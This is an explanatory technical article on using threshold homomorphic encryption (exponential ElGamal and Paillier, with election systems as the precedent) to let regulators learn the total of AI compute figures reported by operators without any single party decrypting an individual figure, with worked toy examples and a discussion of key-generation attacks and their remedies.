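# Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Summing Compute Figures Without a Single Decryptor

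## Encrypted sums of compute figures and the split key

Threshold homomorphic encryption is a method for adding numbers while they stay encrypted and then decrypting the sum with a key split among several parties. "Homomorphic" means that anyone can add the encrypted numbers without decrypting them. "Threshold" means that some minimum number of key holders must act together to decrypt anything. The best-known use is in elections, where votes need to be counted without anyone seeing an individual ballot.

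The same arithmetic would work for the computing that cloud and data-center operators use (called "compute" in AI policy). Each operator could encrypt its figure for a given period, anyone could add up the encrypted figures, and a government or treaty body would learn the total. Who holds the pieces of the key mostly determines whether anyone could also read a single operator's figure.

### Who wants a total, and who would rather not contribute

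Most rules and proposals about AI compute concern single training runs, and a national total does little to enforce limits on those. The EU AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps that chips perform. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, required reports on large training runs and clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) tabulates eight proposals on international agreements and their verification, four of which set numerical thresholds for the operations in a training run or for processing speed. Their outright bans on training start at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have an international authority monitor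 every run above a set level.

The case for a total rests on other needs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers keep records that would, among other things, show governments how national compute use is changing and how it affects the environment. Providers already have the raw data, because they log how many hours each customer uses their AI chips for billing, but nobody has a way to combine the records across providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates billing records as usable today but notes that each provider's records cover only that provider.

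That gap also lets a customer evade reporting by splitting one training run across several providers, so that none of them sees a reportable quantity. Heim and colleagues call for providers to exchange information in some privacy-preserving way to catch this. One natural candidate for this exchange would be the sum of a customer's hours across all providers.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides treaty verification into subgoals, one of which is to account for the use of every known AI data center. One option it describes is to check that the declared uses add up to the total an inspector would expect from sensors such as power meters. The paper proposes this check for data centers, but a treaty body might well want the same comparison for a whole country.

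Operators have reasons to keep their compute figures private. A competitor could use a quarterly figure to work out how fast a rival is expanding, and Heim and colleagues warn of commercial sensitivities and possible antitrust problems when providers share details about their clients' training runs. The US Constitution probably does not prevent the government from requiring these figures. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that the government can require objective metrics, such as the processing power a customer used, but that compelled access to customers' encrypted data may be an unconstitutional search. Under that distinction, the government could require a count of chip-hours.

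The EU already regulates a similar problem, the reporting of data centers' energy and water use. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of data centers above a threshold of 500 kW of installed computing equipment to send yearly figures to a European database. The public sees only national and EU-wide aggregates. The Commission can see every individual figure, each member state can see those from its own territory, and both must keep them confidential. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, found that the confidentiality clause matches almost word for word a text that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had proposed. Their sources said the Commission feared that operators would stop reporting if the figures were published. Even with confidentiality, only 36% of eligible data centers had reported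 by April 2026, and the Commission considered 80% of the data reliable.

The United States is at an earlier stage. EIA (2026), the federal energy statistics agency, told Senator Elizabeth Warren in April that it planned a mandatory survey of data centers after two rounds of voluntary pilots. It had picked 196 companies for the first round.

Under the European rule, officials hold every figure and promise not to release it. With a split key, confidentiality would depend less on that promise, because an official with one piece of the key could not read an individual figure even if a minister or a court demanded it. An operator that distrusts the regulator, or a state that distrusts the treaty body, might agree to report under this arrangement but not under others.

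An objection to this has already come up in the European dispute. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause may breach EU transparency rules, in particular the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. If the public has a right to a figure, a scheme that stops even the regulator from reading it restricts access further. The claim is weaker for chip-hours than for water or emissions, but chip-hours are related closely enough to electricity that somebody would surely make it.

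No published proposal for compute reporting appears to use a split-key sum, though one may exist in a document that few people have read. None of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's taxonomy is one. The nearest is a scheme in which several parties must each sign cryptographically before a large training run can start. It divides the authority to start a run rather than the ability to read data, and it has no prototype. For now, evidence about how split-key systems behave has to come from elections, industrial and device data, and the custody of other important keys.

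### Adding without decrypting

Encryption turns a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable ciphertext. In older systems, the same secret key encrypts and decrypts, so the sender and receiver must agree on it beforehand. Public-key encryption uses two keys. Anyone may have the public key, which only encrypts. The decryption key stays secret and is the only practical way to recover the plaintext, because computing that key from the public key is infeasible.

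The relevant schemes also mix a fresh random number into every encryption, so that two encryptions of the same figure look unrelated. Without it, someone who suspected that an operator had reported 2,200 could check by encrypting 2,200 under the public key and comparing the ciphertexts.

Additively homomorphic encryption has one further property. There is an operation on ciphertexts, written ⊙ here, such that

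Enc(a) ⊙ Enc(b) = Enc(a + b),

where the right-hand side stands for some valid encryption of the sum. In exponential ElGamal and Paillier, the two classic schemes of this type, the operation is multiplication. It requires no secret, so a complete outsider can do the adding. Keeler and Smyth (2026), in *Secrecy and Verifiability*, work through a toy case in which one voter encrypts a 2 and another encrypts a 1. Multiplying the ciphertexts gives a third that decrypts to 3, and neither vote has to be opened on the way.

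Keeler and Smyth point out that every homomorphic scheme is malleable, meaning that a stranger can turn a valid ciphertext into another with related contents. Somebody could add a billion chip-hours to an operator's encrypted figure without knowing what the figure was. So operators would have to sign what they send, and everyone would need a common record to check against. Election systems use a bulletin board for this, a public log that anyone can read and from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.

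### Splitting the key

With an ordinary key pair, whoever has the decryption key can read everything. Keeler and Smyth note that in an election, one compromised key exposes all the ballots. Secret sharing deals with this by giving each of several key holders a share, a piece of the key that is useless by itself. A quorum is a set of key holders whose shares together are enough to decrypt.

The simplest way to split the key is additive sharing, in which the shares add up to the key. For example, three people could share the key 13, with all arithmetic done modulo 31, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 31. (Real keys have dozens or hundreds of digits.) Two of the shares are random, say 5 and 20, and the third is 19, so that the three add up to 44, which leaves a remainder of 13. Two holders who combine their shares learn nothing about the key, since for every possible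 key there is a third share that would produce it. The weakness is that all three holders must take part, so if one of them loses a share, the key is lost.

Adi Shamir's method of 1979 tolerates losses. It allows a k-of-n arrangement, in which any k of the n key holders form a quorum, and it relies on a fact from school algebra: two points fix a straight line, three points fix a parabola, and in general k points fix a polynomial of degree at most k − 1. To share the key 13 so that any three of five holders suffice, choose two random coefficients, here 9 and 2, and form

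f(x) = 13 + 9x + 2x² (mod 31).

The key is f(0) = 13. The shares are f(1) through f(5), which are 24, 8, 27, 19 and 15.

Any three holders can recover f(0) by multiplying their shares by fixed weights and adding the results. The weight for a holder at position i is the product, over each other participant j, of j/(j − i). Holders 1, 2 and 3 have weights 3, −3 and 1, so they compute 72 − 24 + 27 = 75, which is 13 modulo 31. Holders 3, 4 and 5 have weights 10, −15 and 6, so they compute 270 − 285 + 90 = 75 and also get 13. Two holders learn nothing about the key, because exactly one polynomial of the right degree passes through their two points and any candidate value at zero, so all 31 keys remain equally likely.

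Raising the threshold k makes collusion harder but makes the key easier to lose. In a 3-of-5 arrangement, any three holders can collude to decrypt anything encrypted under the key, and losing three shares makes the key unusable. Additive sharing among five holders requires all five to collude, but losing even one share makes the key unusable.

The holders can decrypt a ciphertext without pooling their shares to rebuild the key. Pooling would defeat the purpose, because whoever combined the shares would have the whole key from then on. In threshold versions of both ElGamal and Paillier, the key is used as an exponent, so each holder can apply its own share to the ciphertext. The results are then combined using the same kind of weighting that would rebuild the key from its shares, with weights that depend only on which holders take part.

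### Five reports and one number

In a hypothetical example, five operators use 2.2, 1.8, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6 billion chip-hours in a quarter, for a total of 7.0 billion. A regulator is allowed to learn only the total.

A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, so 2.2 billion in a quarter is about a million chips running continuously. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, or about 130 million chip-hours. Because chips differ in speed, a real scheme would probably convert hours into operations first. The simplest conversion that Heim and colleagues describe multiplies a chip's peak speed by its time in use and an assumed utilization rate.

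Suppose any three of five key holders form a quorum. The key holders need not be the operators, and choosing them is a separate problem. The procedure has five steps.

1. Key generation. The key holders need a public key and five shares of the matching decryption key. A trusted dealer could create the whole key and hand out the shares, but a dealer that kept a copy could decrypt alone. In distributed key generation, by contrast, each holder picks a random number, deals shares of it to all the others, and adds up the pieces it receives. The decryption key is the sum of those random numbers, a sum that nobody ever computes. The public key goes on the public log.

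2. Encryption. The schemes work on whole numbers, so the operators count in millions of chip-hours: 2,200, 1,800, 1,500, 900 and 600. Each encrypts its number under the public key, signs the ciphertext and posts it. That ciphertext is the operator's report.

3. Combination. Anyone multiplies the five reports together. The product is the aggregate ciphertext, an encryption of 7,000. Since the reports are on the log, any doubter can repeat the multiplication.

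4. Partial decryption. Three key holders each take the aggregate ciphertext, apply their share to it, and publish the outcome, preferably with a proof that they used the right share. The share itself stays where it was.

5. Opening. Anyone combines the three partial decryptions, using the weights for those three holders, and obtains 7,000, or 7.0 billion chip-hours. With only two of them there is nothing to see.

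Nothing in these steps prevents a quorum that can decrypt the total from also decrypting any single report, because the reports are encrypted under the same key. If three key holders copied the first operator's report from the log and ran steps 4 and 5 on it, they would get 2,200. If they did so in private, there would be no record of it in the log.

So the condition that the regulator may learn "nothing else" is a rule for key holders to follow, and the mathematics does not enforce it. The way the key is split determines how many parties would have to break the rule. That number is one if the regulator has the whole key, three in a 3-of-5 arrangement, and one again if a single ministry controls three of the five shares.

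Even if the quorum is honest, the published total can reveal information when there are few contributors. The largest operator can subtract its own 2.2 from the total of 7.0 and learn that its four competitors used 4.8 combined. Encryption also doesn't ensure that a report is true. An operator that encrypts 1,200 instead of 2,200 still produces a valid total, 6.0. Detecting the false report requires outside evidence, such as a record of a data center's network traffic, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to compare with declared workloads.

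## Exponential ElGamal: summing votes in Helios, Belenios and ElectionGuard

Most verifiable election systems encrypt ballots with a scheme that Taher ElGamal published in 1985. *REACTIVE* (Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, 2024) calls its adoption overwhelming. Exponential ElGamal, a variant that allows encrypted votes to be added together, became a standard way to count them after Ronald Cramer, Rosario Gennaro and Berry Schoenmakers built a voting protocol on it in 1997.

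Three current systems follow that protocol closely. Helios runs online elections for universities and associations, and Belenios is a French academic system based on Helios. ElectionGuard is a toolkit that Microsoft began in 2018 for makers of voting equipment to build into their products. *ElectionGuard* (Benaloh, Naehrig and colleagues, 2024) reports that the toolkit has been used in public elections in five US states. Helios and Belenios call the key holders trustees, and ElectionGuard calls them guardians.

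### From a figure to a ciphertext

The scheme works modulo a large prime p, with a fixed number g. The powers of g run through q different values and then return to 1, so exponents wrap around like hours on a clock with q positions. A computer can raise g to a 70-digit power almost instantly. Recovering s from g^s is the discrete logarithm problem, and no published method solves it on an ordinary computer in practical time if p and q are large enough. ElectionGuard's p has 4,096 bits, or 1,234 decimal digits, and its q has 256 bits. Many newer systems replace the integers with points on an elliptic curve, which makes ciphertexts much smaller but takes more specialized knowledge to program. ElectionGuard's designers stayed with integers so that more people could write a program that checks an election.

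The decryption key is a random number s below q, and the public key is h = g^s. To encrypt a figure m, an operator picks a fresh random r and publishes the pair

(c₁, c₂) = (g^r, g^m · h^r).

The second number is g^m multiplied by a mask, h^r. Whoever has s can compute the mask from the first number, because c₁^s = g^(rs) = h^r, and divide it out to get g^m. An outsider sees g^r and h but can't combine them into h^r. Keeler and Smyth name the underlying assumption as decisional Diffie–Hellman, under which nobody who is given g^a and g^b for secret random a and b can efficiently tell g^(ab) from a random power of g. If that holds, the mask looks random and so does the masked figure.

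The word "exponential" refers to the position of m. In ElGamal's original scheme, the message itself takes the place of g^m, and multiplying two ciphertexts multiplies the messages. With the message in the exponent, the same multiplication adds, because g² · g³ = g⁵. Two reports multiplied number by number give

(g^(r+r′), g^(m+m′) · h^(r+r′)),

which is an ordinary encryption of m + m′ with randomness r + r′.

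Splitting the key adds little to the scheme. If the shares s₁, s₂ and s₃ add up to s, each key holder computes c₁^(sᵢ) from the aggregate ciphertext and publishes it as a partial decryption. Multiplying the three partial decryptions adds the exponents and gives the mask, c₁^s, without anyone computing s. In a k-of-n arrangement, whoever combines the partial decryptions first raises each one to its holder's weight, calculated as in Shamir's method but modulo q.

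### Three reports worked by hand

For example, let p = 23 and g = 2. The powers of 2 modulo 23 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat, so q = 11. Three key holders have the additive shares 3, 5 and 9. These add up to 17, so s = 17 mod 11 = 6 and the public key is h = 2⁶ mod 23 = 18.

Three operators report 2, 3 and 4 units of compute.

| | Figure | r | c₁ | c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
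| Operator A | 2 | 1 | 2¹ = 2 | 2² · 18¹ = 3 |
| Operator B | 3 | 4 | 2⁴ = 16 | 2³ · 18⁴ = 9 |
| Operator C | 4 | 5 | 2⁵ = 9 | 2⁴ · 18⁵ = 2 |
| Product of the reports | 9 | 10 | 12 | 8 |

The aggregate ciphertext is (12, 8). The key holders raise 12 to their shares modulo 23 and publish 12³ = 3, 12⁵ = 18 and 12⁹ = 4. Their product is 216, which is 9 modulo 23, so the mask is 9. Dividing 8 by 9 means multiplying 8 by 18, because 9 · 18 leaves a remainder of 1. This gives 144, which is 6 modulo 23. In the list of powers, 6 is 2⁹, so the total is 9.

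The same three shares can decrypt operator A's report, (2, 3), with the same arithmetic as for (12, 8). They give 2³ = 8, 2⁵ = 9 and 2⁹ = 6, whose product is 18 modulo 23. Dividing 3 by 18 leaves 4, which is 2², so A's figure is 2. A drew r = 1 in this example, which makes the report easy to decrypt even without the shares. With a 256-bit q, the chance of drawing 1 is negligible.

### Searching for the total

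Decryption produces g^total, and recovering the total from it requires solving a discrete logarithm, the same problem whose difficulty protects the key. This is feasible here only because the total is small. An outsider can't run the same search on an encrypted report, because the mask must be removed first.

In an election, the tally can't exceed the number of votes cast, and ElectionGuard looks the answer up in a precomputed table. Compute figures can be much larger, so the search needs a better method than trying every value. The usual one, baby-step giant-step, takes about √N steps in each of two stages if the answer is below N:

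1. Choose a step length w of about √N, and store g⁰, g¹, g² and so on up to g^(w−1) in a table. These are the baby steps.
2. Take the decrypted value and divide it by g^w, again and again, until the result appears in the table. These are the giant steps.
3. If the result appears after i divisions and matches g^j in the table, the total is i · w + j.

In the toy case N is 11, so w = 4 is large enough, and the table holds 1, 2, 4 and 8. The decrypted value is 6. Dividing by 2⁴ gives 9, which is not in the table. Dividing again gives 2, which is in the table as 2¹, so the total is 2 · 4 + 1 = 9.

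The hypothetical industry total of 7 billion chip-hours requires about 84,000 steps each way, which a laptop does quickly. The choice of unit matters a great deal, because the same total is roughly 10²⁸ when counted in operations. This conversion uses the estimate by Heim and colleagues that a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 130 million H100 chip-hours.

| Unit of the reports | Total in that unit | Steps each way |
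|---|---|---|
| One operation | about 10²⁸ | about 10¹⁴ |
| 10²⁰ operations | about 10⁸ | about 10,000 |
| One chip-hour | 7 billion | about 84,000 |
| One million chip-hours | 7,000 | about 84 |

A table of 10¹⁴ entries would fill a petabyte at ten bytes each, and a processor doing a million steps per second would need about three years for the search. A rich government could manage that with many machines, but doing it every quarter would waste money. Coarser units avoid the problem with almost no loss of accuracy. If five operators each round to the nearest million chip-hours, the total is off by at most 2.5 million, or 0.04% of 7 billion. The assumptions needed to convert hours into operations would surely introduce a larger error.

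### Proving that a partial decryption is right

A key holder could publish a wrong number as its partial decryption. The total would then usually be too large for any search to find, and nobody could tell which key holder was at fault. So election systems require each key holder to prove that it used its real share, without revealing the share. The standard proof comes from David Chaum and Torben Pedersen.

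It relies on a value that became public when the key was made, hᵢ = g^(sᵢ). The key holder has published dᵢ = c₁^(sᵢ) as its partial decryption and needs to show that the exponent is the same in both. It does so in three moves:

1. It picks a random u and computes a = g^u and b = c₁^u.
2. It computes a challenge e by running a, b, the ciphertext and some identifying details through a hash function, which turns them into a number that nobody can steer.
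3. It publishes the response v = u − e · sᵢ (mod q) along with the challenge.

Anyone can then check that g^v · hᵢ^e = a and that c₁^v · dᵢ^e = b. In the toy case, the first key holder has the share 3, the public value 8 and the partial decryption 3. Suppose it draws u = 7, which gives a = 2⁷ = 13 and b = 12⁷ = 16, and the hash gives e = 4. The response v is 7 − 4 · 3 = −5, or 6 modulo 11. Both checks hold, since 2⁶ · 8⁴ = 13 and 12⁶ · 3⁴ = 16.

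A key holder that used a different exponent for dᵢ could satisfy both equations for at most one value of the challenge. It must choose a and b before it learns the challenge, so its chance of success on each attempt is 1 in 11 in the toy case and about 1 in 10⁷⁷ in ElectionGuard.

The response hides the share only if u stays secret and the key holder never reuses it. Gaudry's *Some ZK security proofs for Belenios* shows, for a simpler proof of the same kind, that two valid responses to different challenges after the same first move reveal the secret exponent. If the first key holder reused u = 7 and got the challenge 9, its response would be 2. Anyone could then calculate the key holder's share as (6 − 2)/(9 − 4) modulo 11, which is 3. The same property makes the proof convincing, since a party that could answer more than one challenge must in effect know the secret.

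According to the draft specification (Helios, 2012), earlier versions of Helios hashed very little context, which made it easy to swap one proof for another. The fourth version added the ciphertext, a fingerprint of the election and the trustee's email address to the hash for each decryption proof. A compute-reporting scheme would need to hash at least the reporting period and the key holder's name.

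Helios publishes a separate decryption proof for each trustee, while ElectionGuard combines its guardians' proofs into one. Each participating guardian first posts a hash of its pair of values a and b, then reveals them, so that nobody can choose its pair after seeing the others. The guardians multiply the pairs together, derive a single challenge and add up their weighted responses, which produces a proof that looks as if one party with the whole key had decrypted. Benaloh and colleagues designed ElectionGuard this way so that a checking program doesn't have to handle absent guardians or the weights that depend on who was present. As a result, the public record no longer shows which guardians took part. The Helios style seems preferable for compute reports, since operators would probably want to know who decrypted what.

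With these proofs, even all the guardians and the election administrator together could not fake the evidence for a false tally, according to Benaloh and colleagues. The proofs don't protect secrecy, which depends on the guardians' honesty, because a correct proof can also accompany the decryption of a single ballot. Before decrypting a ciphertext, guardians are therefore supposed to check that the public record lists it for decryption and that it combines the ballots it should. Version 2.1 of the specification, the latest that ElectionGuard lists, makes verifying the record a step before the tally.

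### Keeping impossible figures out

One bad report can ruin the sum. If an operator encrypts a random 77-digit number, nobody can find the total by search. A subtler operator could encrypt a negative number. In the toy case, exponents wrap around at 11, so a report of 10 acts as −1 and lowers the total by 1.

Elections have the same problem, because a voter could encrypt 1,000 votes, or minus 1,000, for one candidate. In Helios, each ciphertext comes with a proof that it contains 0 or 1. This consists of two Chaum–Pedersen proofs, one for each possible value. The voter completes the true one honestly and fakes the other by choosing its challenge in advance, and an observer can't tell which is fake. The two challenges must add up to the hash output, so the voter can choose only one of them freely and can't fake both proofs.

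The same method works for any range, but Helios needs one branch for every possible value, which would mean thousands of branches for a compute figure in millions of chip-hours. The standard shortcut is to write the figure in binary and encrypt each digit separately, with a proof that it is 0 or 1. Anyone can then reassemble the encrypted figure by addition. Thirteen binary digits cover values up to 8,191. At ElectionGuard's sizes of 8,192 bits per ciphertext and 1,024 bits per proof, a 13-digit report would take up about 15 kilobytes.

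These proofs also limit the malleability that makes homomorphic encryption risky. A stranger can still turn an operator's ciphertext into an encryption of a different figure, but can't supply a valid proof for the altered version. An operator could still submit a false figure within the permitted range.

### Making a key that nobody holds

In the simplest form of distributed key generation, each key holder makes an ordinary key pair and publishes the public half. The joint public key is the product of these public halves. In the toy case, which works modulo 23, the three holders publish 2³ = 8, 2⁵ = 9 and 2⁹ = 6. The joint public key h is 8 · 9 · 6 = 18, and its matching private key is 6, which nobody has ever computed.

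Each holder must also prove that it knows the exponent behind its public value. It does this with a Schnorr proof, which has the same three moves as the Chaum–Pedersen proof but only one equation to check. Without this proof, the last holder to publish could choose its value after seeing the others', so that the product was a public key whose secret exponent it already knew.

Benaloh and colleagues list Helios, Belenios and the Swiss internet voting system as users of this one-round protocol. They like that it fits in a dozen lines of Python, which a knowledgeable trustee could review on the spot during a key ceremony. As with any additive sharing, decryption is impossible if a share is lost, and one such loss left the International Association for Cryptologic Research without an election result in 2025. Backups reduce this risk: if three trustees sit around a table and each gives a copy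 of their share to the person on their left, any two of them have all three shares, which turns a 3-of-3 arrangement into a 2-of-3 one.

For other thresholds, election systems use variations on a protocol by Torben Pedersen. It combines the one-round idea with Shamir's polynomials:

1. Each key holder i picks a random polynomial Pᵢ of degree k − 1. The value at zero, Pᵢ(0), is its contribution to the key. It publishes g raised to each coefficient, which commits it to the polynomial without revealing it. Call these published values Aᵢ₀, Aᵢ₁ and so on.
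2. It privately sends Pᵢ(j) to every other key holder j.
3. Each recipient j checks that g^(Pᵢ(j)) equals Aᵢ₀ · Aᵢ₁^j · Aᵢ₂^(j²) and so on through the coefficients. If the check fails, it complains.
4. The joint public key is the product of all the Aᵢ₀. Each key holder adds up the values it received, including the one from its own polynomial, and the sum is its share.

This works because a sum of polynomials is another polynomial of the same degree or lower. Its value at zero is the joint decryption key, and each share is a point on it.

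The drawback is complexity. Key holders must either be present together or connect several times, and they need private channels to each other. Benaloh and colleagues doubt that even an expert would be comfortable reviewing the code during a ceremony. This may be tolerable for a small group of institutions. Shoup (2025) describes a deliberately simple way to send and verify the shares. It is slower than the alternatives but should perform acceptably for up to about 13 key holders who run it only occasionally. A compute scheme with five key holders would be well within that range.

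### How one key holder can fix the joint key

Pedersen designed the protocol for groups in which most members are honest. Without an honest majority, it has a serious flaw. Cryptographers have long known about this flaw, but it still appeared in the election literature.

Take the three key holders again, with the same p and g, in a 3-of-3 arrangement under Pedersen's protocol. The first two are honest. They publish 8 and 9 as g raised to their contributions, along with the values for their other coefficients. The third waits for these and then does the following:

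1. It decides that the joint decryption key will be 4, so the joint public key must be 2⁴ = 16.
2. It divides 16 by 8 · 9 to get 13, and publishes 13 as g raised to its own contribution. It doesn't know that contribution. (With numbers this small it could look it up, but with real ones it could not.)
3. It picks two arbitrary numbers, 6 and 9, and sends them to the first and second holders as their values from its polynomial.
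4. It publishes 3 and 4 for its two remaining coefficients, having calculated them so that both checks will succeed. That is two equations with two unknowns, and it can solve them without knowing any of the exponents.

The first holder checks that 2⁶ and 13 · 3 · 4 both equal 18. The second checks that 2⁹ and 13 · 3² · 4⁴ both equal 6. Both checks pass, so the two holders accept 16 as the public key, and the published record looks exactly like that of an honest run. But the third holder knows the decryption key and can read every report alone, even though decryption is supposed to require three parties.

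Benaloh and colleagues give an example in which two of the three holders are corrupt and only one checks. They add that the attack works whenever the honest holders together receive too few values to reconstruct the dishonest holder's polynomial. It takes three points to determine a parabola and the two honest holders have only two, so the third holder can carry out the attack alone.

Raising the threshold therefore makes the unprotected protocol more vulnerable to this attack. In a 3-of-5 arrangement, the attack requires three dishonest holders, who could decrypt everything anyway. It requires only two in a 4-of-5 arrangement, and only one in a 5-of-5 arrangement, which a regulator might choose to reassure nervous operators.

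If the scheme required each holder to prove that it had used its share, the first honest decryption would expose the fraud, because the third holder doesn't know its own share and couldn't give the proof. But by then the operators would have sent in their reports, and the third holder could have read them all.

### Three ways to stop it

The first remedy is for each key holder to post a hash of its public values, and to publish the values themselves only after all the hashes are posted. The third holder in the example would then have had to choose 13 before seeing the 8 and the 9. Chen and Lindell, in *Feldman’s Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* (2024), use such commitments because a late sender could otherwise bias the joint key. They also require each sender to prove that it knows its whole polynomial. This proof is unnecessary when most parties are honest, because the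 values the honest parties receive are enough to determine the polynomial, but that is not guaranteed with a dishonest majority.

ElectionGuard skips the commitment round and instead has each guardian attach a Schnorr proof of knowledge to every value it publishes for its polynomial. The third holder can't produce a proof for 13 because it doesn't know which power of g gives 13. Benaloh and colleagues proved that the resulting encryption is as secure as ordinary single-key ElGamal for any threshold k, as long as fewer than k guardians are corrupt.

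Belenios uses a third solution, which differs slightly from the protocol its specification cites. *Distributed ElGamal à la Pedersen* (2013), by Cortier, Galindo and colleagues, describes that protocol, a version of Helios with arbitrary thresholds, and gives a security proof. Benaloh and colleagues found that the proof overlooks the case of a dishonest majority and that the protocol is open to the attack. The Belenios software, however, requires each trustee to prove that it knows its final share, the sum of the values it received. The third holder doesn't know its final share, so the attack fails during key generation, before anyone has encrypted a ballot.

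As far as Benaloh and colleagues could tell, nobody had used this safeguard before, and there was no valid proof that it was enough. They supplied one. It shows that anyone who could break Belenios encryption while controlling up to k − 1 trustees could also break ordinary ElGamal. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who wants to break an ordinary ElGamal public key, without knowing its decryption key, plays all the honest trustees in a key generation with the attacker.
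2. They pass off that public key as one honest trustee's contribution. The attacker sees at most k − 1 values from the matching polynomial, too few to fix it, so random numbers look right.
3. The corrupt trustees have to prove that they know their final shares. As in Gaudry's argument, a party that can give such proofs must know the secrets, and they can be extracted.
4. From these shares and the values exchanged earlier, it is possible to calculate the sum of the corrupt trustees' contributions. Together with the honest contributions that they chose themselves, this accounts for the whole joint key except the part they want to break.
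5. They can therefore convert any ciphertext under the ordinary key into one under the joint key and hand it to the attacker. If the attacker can tell what is inside, so can they.

The result assumes that the attacker chooses which trustees to corrupt before the protocol starts. Without a commitment round, a trustee that sends its contribution late can still influence the joint public key, for example by trying many contributions until the key has a particular last digit. The result shows that this influence doesn't help the trustee decrypt.

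For a new scheme, having one of the three remedies matters more than which one it is. The episode is still a reason to be cautious about writing the protocol from scratch. Specialists published a flawed proof in 2013, a widely used system cited it for years, and the system was safe only because its software differed from the paper.

### Making sure it is the right key

All three remedies assume that the key holders see the same public log and that the messages on it are genuine. Otherwise an administrator could play every key holder's part in the key generation and publish a key that only the administrator can use. Key holders therefore need to confirm that the published key is the one they made.

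Digital signatures would solve this if each key holder had a certified signing key. Election trustees rarely do, and Benaloh and colleagues point out that certificates from one central authority could undermine the point of dividing the key. The makers of Verificatum, another voting system with a threshold key, suggest that operators bring their laptops to a meeting and exchange keys in person. Belenios trustees check that their own certificates appear in the published election data. ElectionGuard uses no signing keys for guardians, but each guardian's software displays a hash of everything it saw during key generation, which the guardian compares with a hash of the published record. If the hashes differ, the guardians investigate and start again.

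Starting again does little harm at that stage because nobody has encrypted anything yet. But it lets any single key holder delay key generation indefinitely, so ElectionGuard replaces a guardian that the investigation identifies as malicious. In a compute scheme, that might mean expelling a government agency or a large cloud company, which is a harder decision than replacing a volunteer. However, unlike volunteers, such organizations generally already have certified signing keys and staff who know how to use them.

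## Threshold Paillier: from a trusted dealer to the Tiresias protocol

Exponential ElGamal leaves the total in an exponent, so recovering it requires a search. The scheme that Pascal Paillier published in 1999 recovers the total by subtraction and division, however large it is. Its drawback is that the key depends on two secret primes, which key holders who distrust each other must create without learning what they are. Cryptographers worked out how to split an existing Paillier key within about a year, but creating one jointly, at a practical speed and under well-tested assumptions, took about two decades more.

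### Encrypting with a product of two primes

The public key is N = PQ, the product of two large secret primes. A typical N has 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits. To encrypt a figure m, an operator picks a fresh random r below N and publishes a single number,

c = (1 + N)^m · r^N mod N².

The first factor contains the figure m, and r^N masks it. Expanding (1 + N)^m gives 1 + mN plus terms divisible by N², which vanish modulo N². The first factor therefore equals 1 + mN, and anyone who saw it without the mask could calculate m. Secrecy depends on the decisional composite residuosity assumption, under which nobody can efficiently tell r^N from a random number modulo N². The assumption fails if someone factors N, as a large enough quantum computer could.

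Multiplying two reports gives (1 + N)^(m+m′) · (rr′)^N, an ordinary encryption of m + m′.

The decryption key is an exponent d that is a multiple of φ(N) = (P − 1)(Q − 1) and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. Raising a ciphertext to the power d has two effects:

1. The mask becomes r^(Nd). Any number that shares no factor with N gives 1 modulo N² when raised to the power N · φ(N), and Nd is a multiple of that power. So the mask turns into 1.
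2. The other factor becomes (1 + N)^(md), or 1 + mdN. Since d is 1 plus a multiple of N, this equals 1 + mN modulo N².

The result is 1 + mN. Subtracting 1 and dividing by N gives m.

For example, let P = 5 and Q = 7, so that N = 35, N² = 1,225 and φ(N) = 4 · 6 = 24. The exponent d = 456 works because 456 = 19 · 24 = 13 · 35 + 1. Two operators report 4 and 7 units of compute.

| | Figure | r | 1 + 35m | r³⁵ mod 1,225 | Ciphertext |
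|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 4 | 2 | 141 | 18 | 88 |
| Operator B | 7 | 3 | 246 | 607 | 1,097 |
| Product of the reports | 11 | 6 | 386 | 1,126 | 986 |

Three key holders have the additive shares 101, 150 and 205, which sum to 456. Each raises the aggregate ciphertext, 986, to the power of its share and publishes the result. These partial decryptions are 461, 176 and 601. Their product is 386 modulo 1,225, so the decrypted total is (386 − 1)/35 = 11. As with ElGamal, the same shares would also decrypt a single report. Applying them to operator A's ciphertext, 88, gives 141, which decrypts to (141 − 1)/35 = 4.

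### Any unit, and several figures at once

The total can be any number below N, and its size doesn't affect decryption time. Counting an industry total in single operations is impractical under exponential ElGamal but works here, because the total has only 29 digits and N has 617.

An operator could use the spare room to pack about twenty figures into one number, with its chip-hours in the lowest 30 digits, its electricity use in the next 30, its water use in the next 30, and so on. Adding such numbers adds each figure separately, as long as no total exceeds 30 digits, so one decryption gives all the totals. Ivan Damgård and Mads Jurik used this technique for elections with several candidates.

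Operators would still have to prove that their figures lie in a permitted range, because figures wrap around here too, at N. An absurdly large figure disrupts the procedure less than under ElGamal, because the key holders can still recover the total and see that something is wrong.

### Why this key is harder to split

In ElGamal, each key holder picks a random number, and any sum of these numbers works as a key. A Paillier key, however, needs an N with exactly two large prime factors, and whoever knows them can decrypt everything. The value φ(N) must also stay secret, because it equals N + 1 − (P + Q). Anyone who knows φ(N) and N can calculate the sum of the primes, and then the primes themselves. In the toy case, N = 35 and φ(N) = 24, so the primes sum to 12 and must be 5 and 7.

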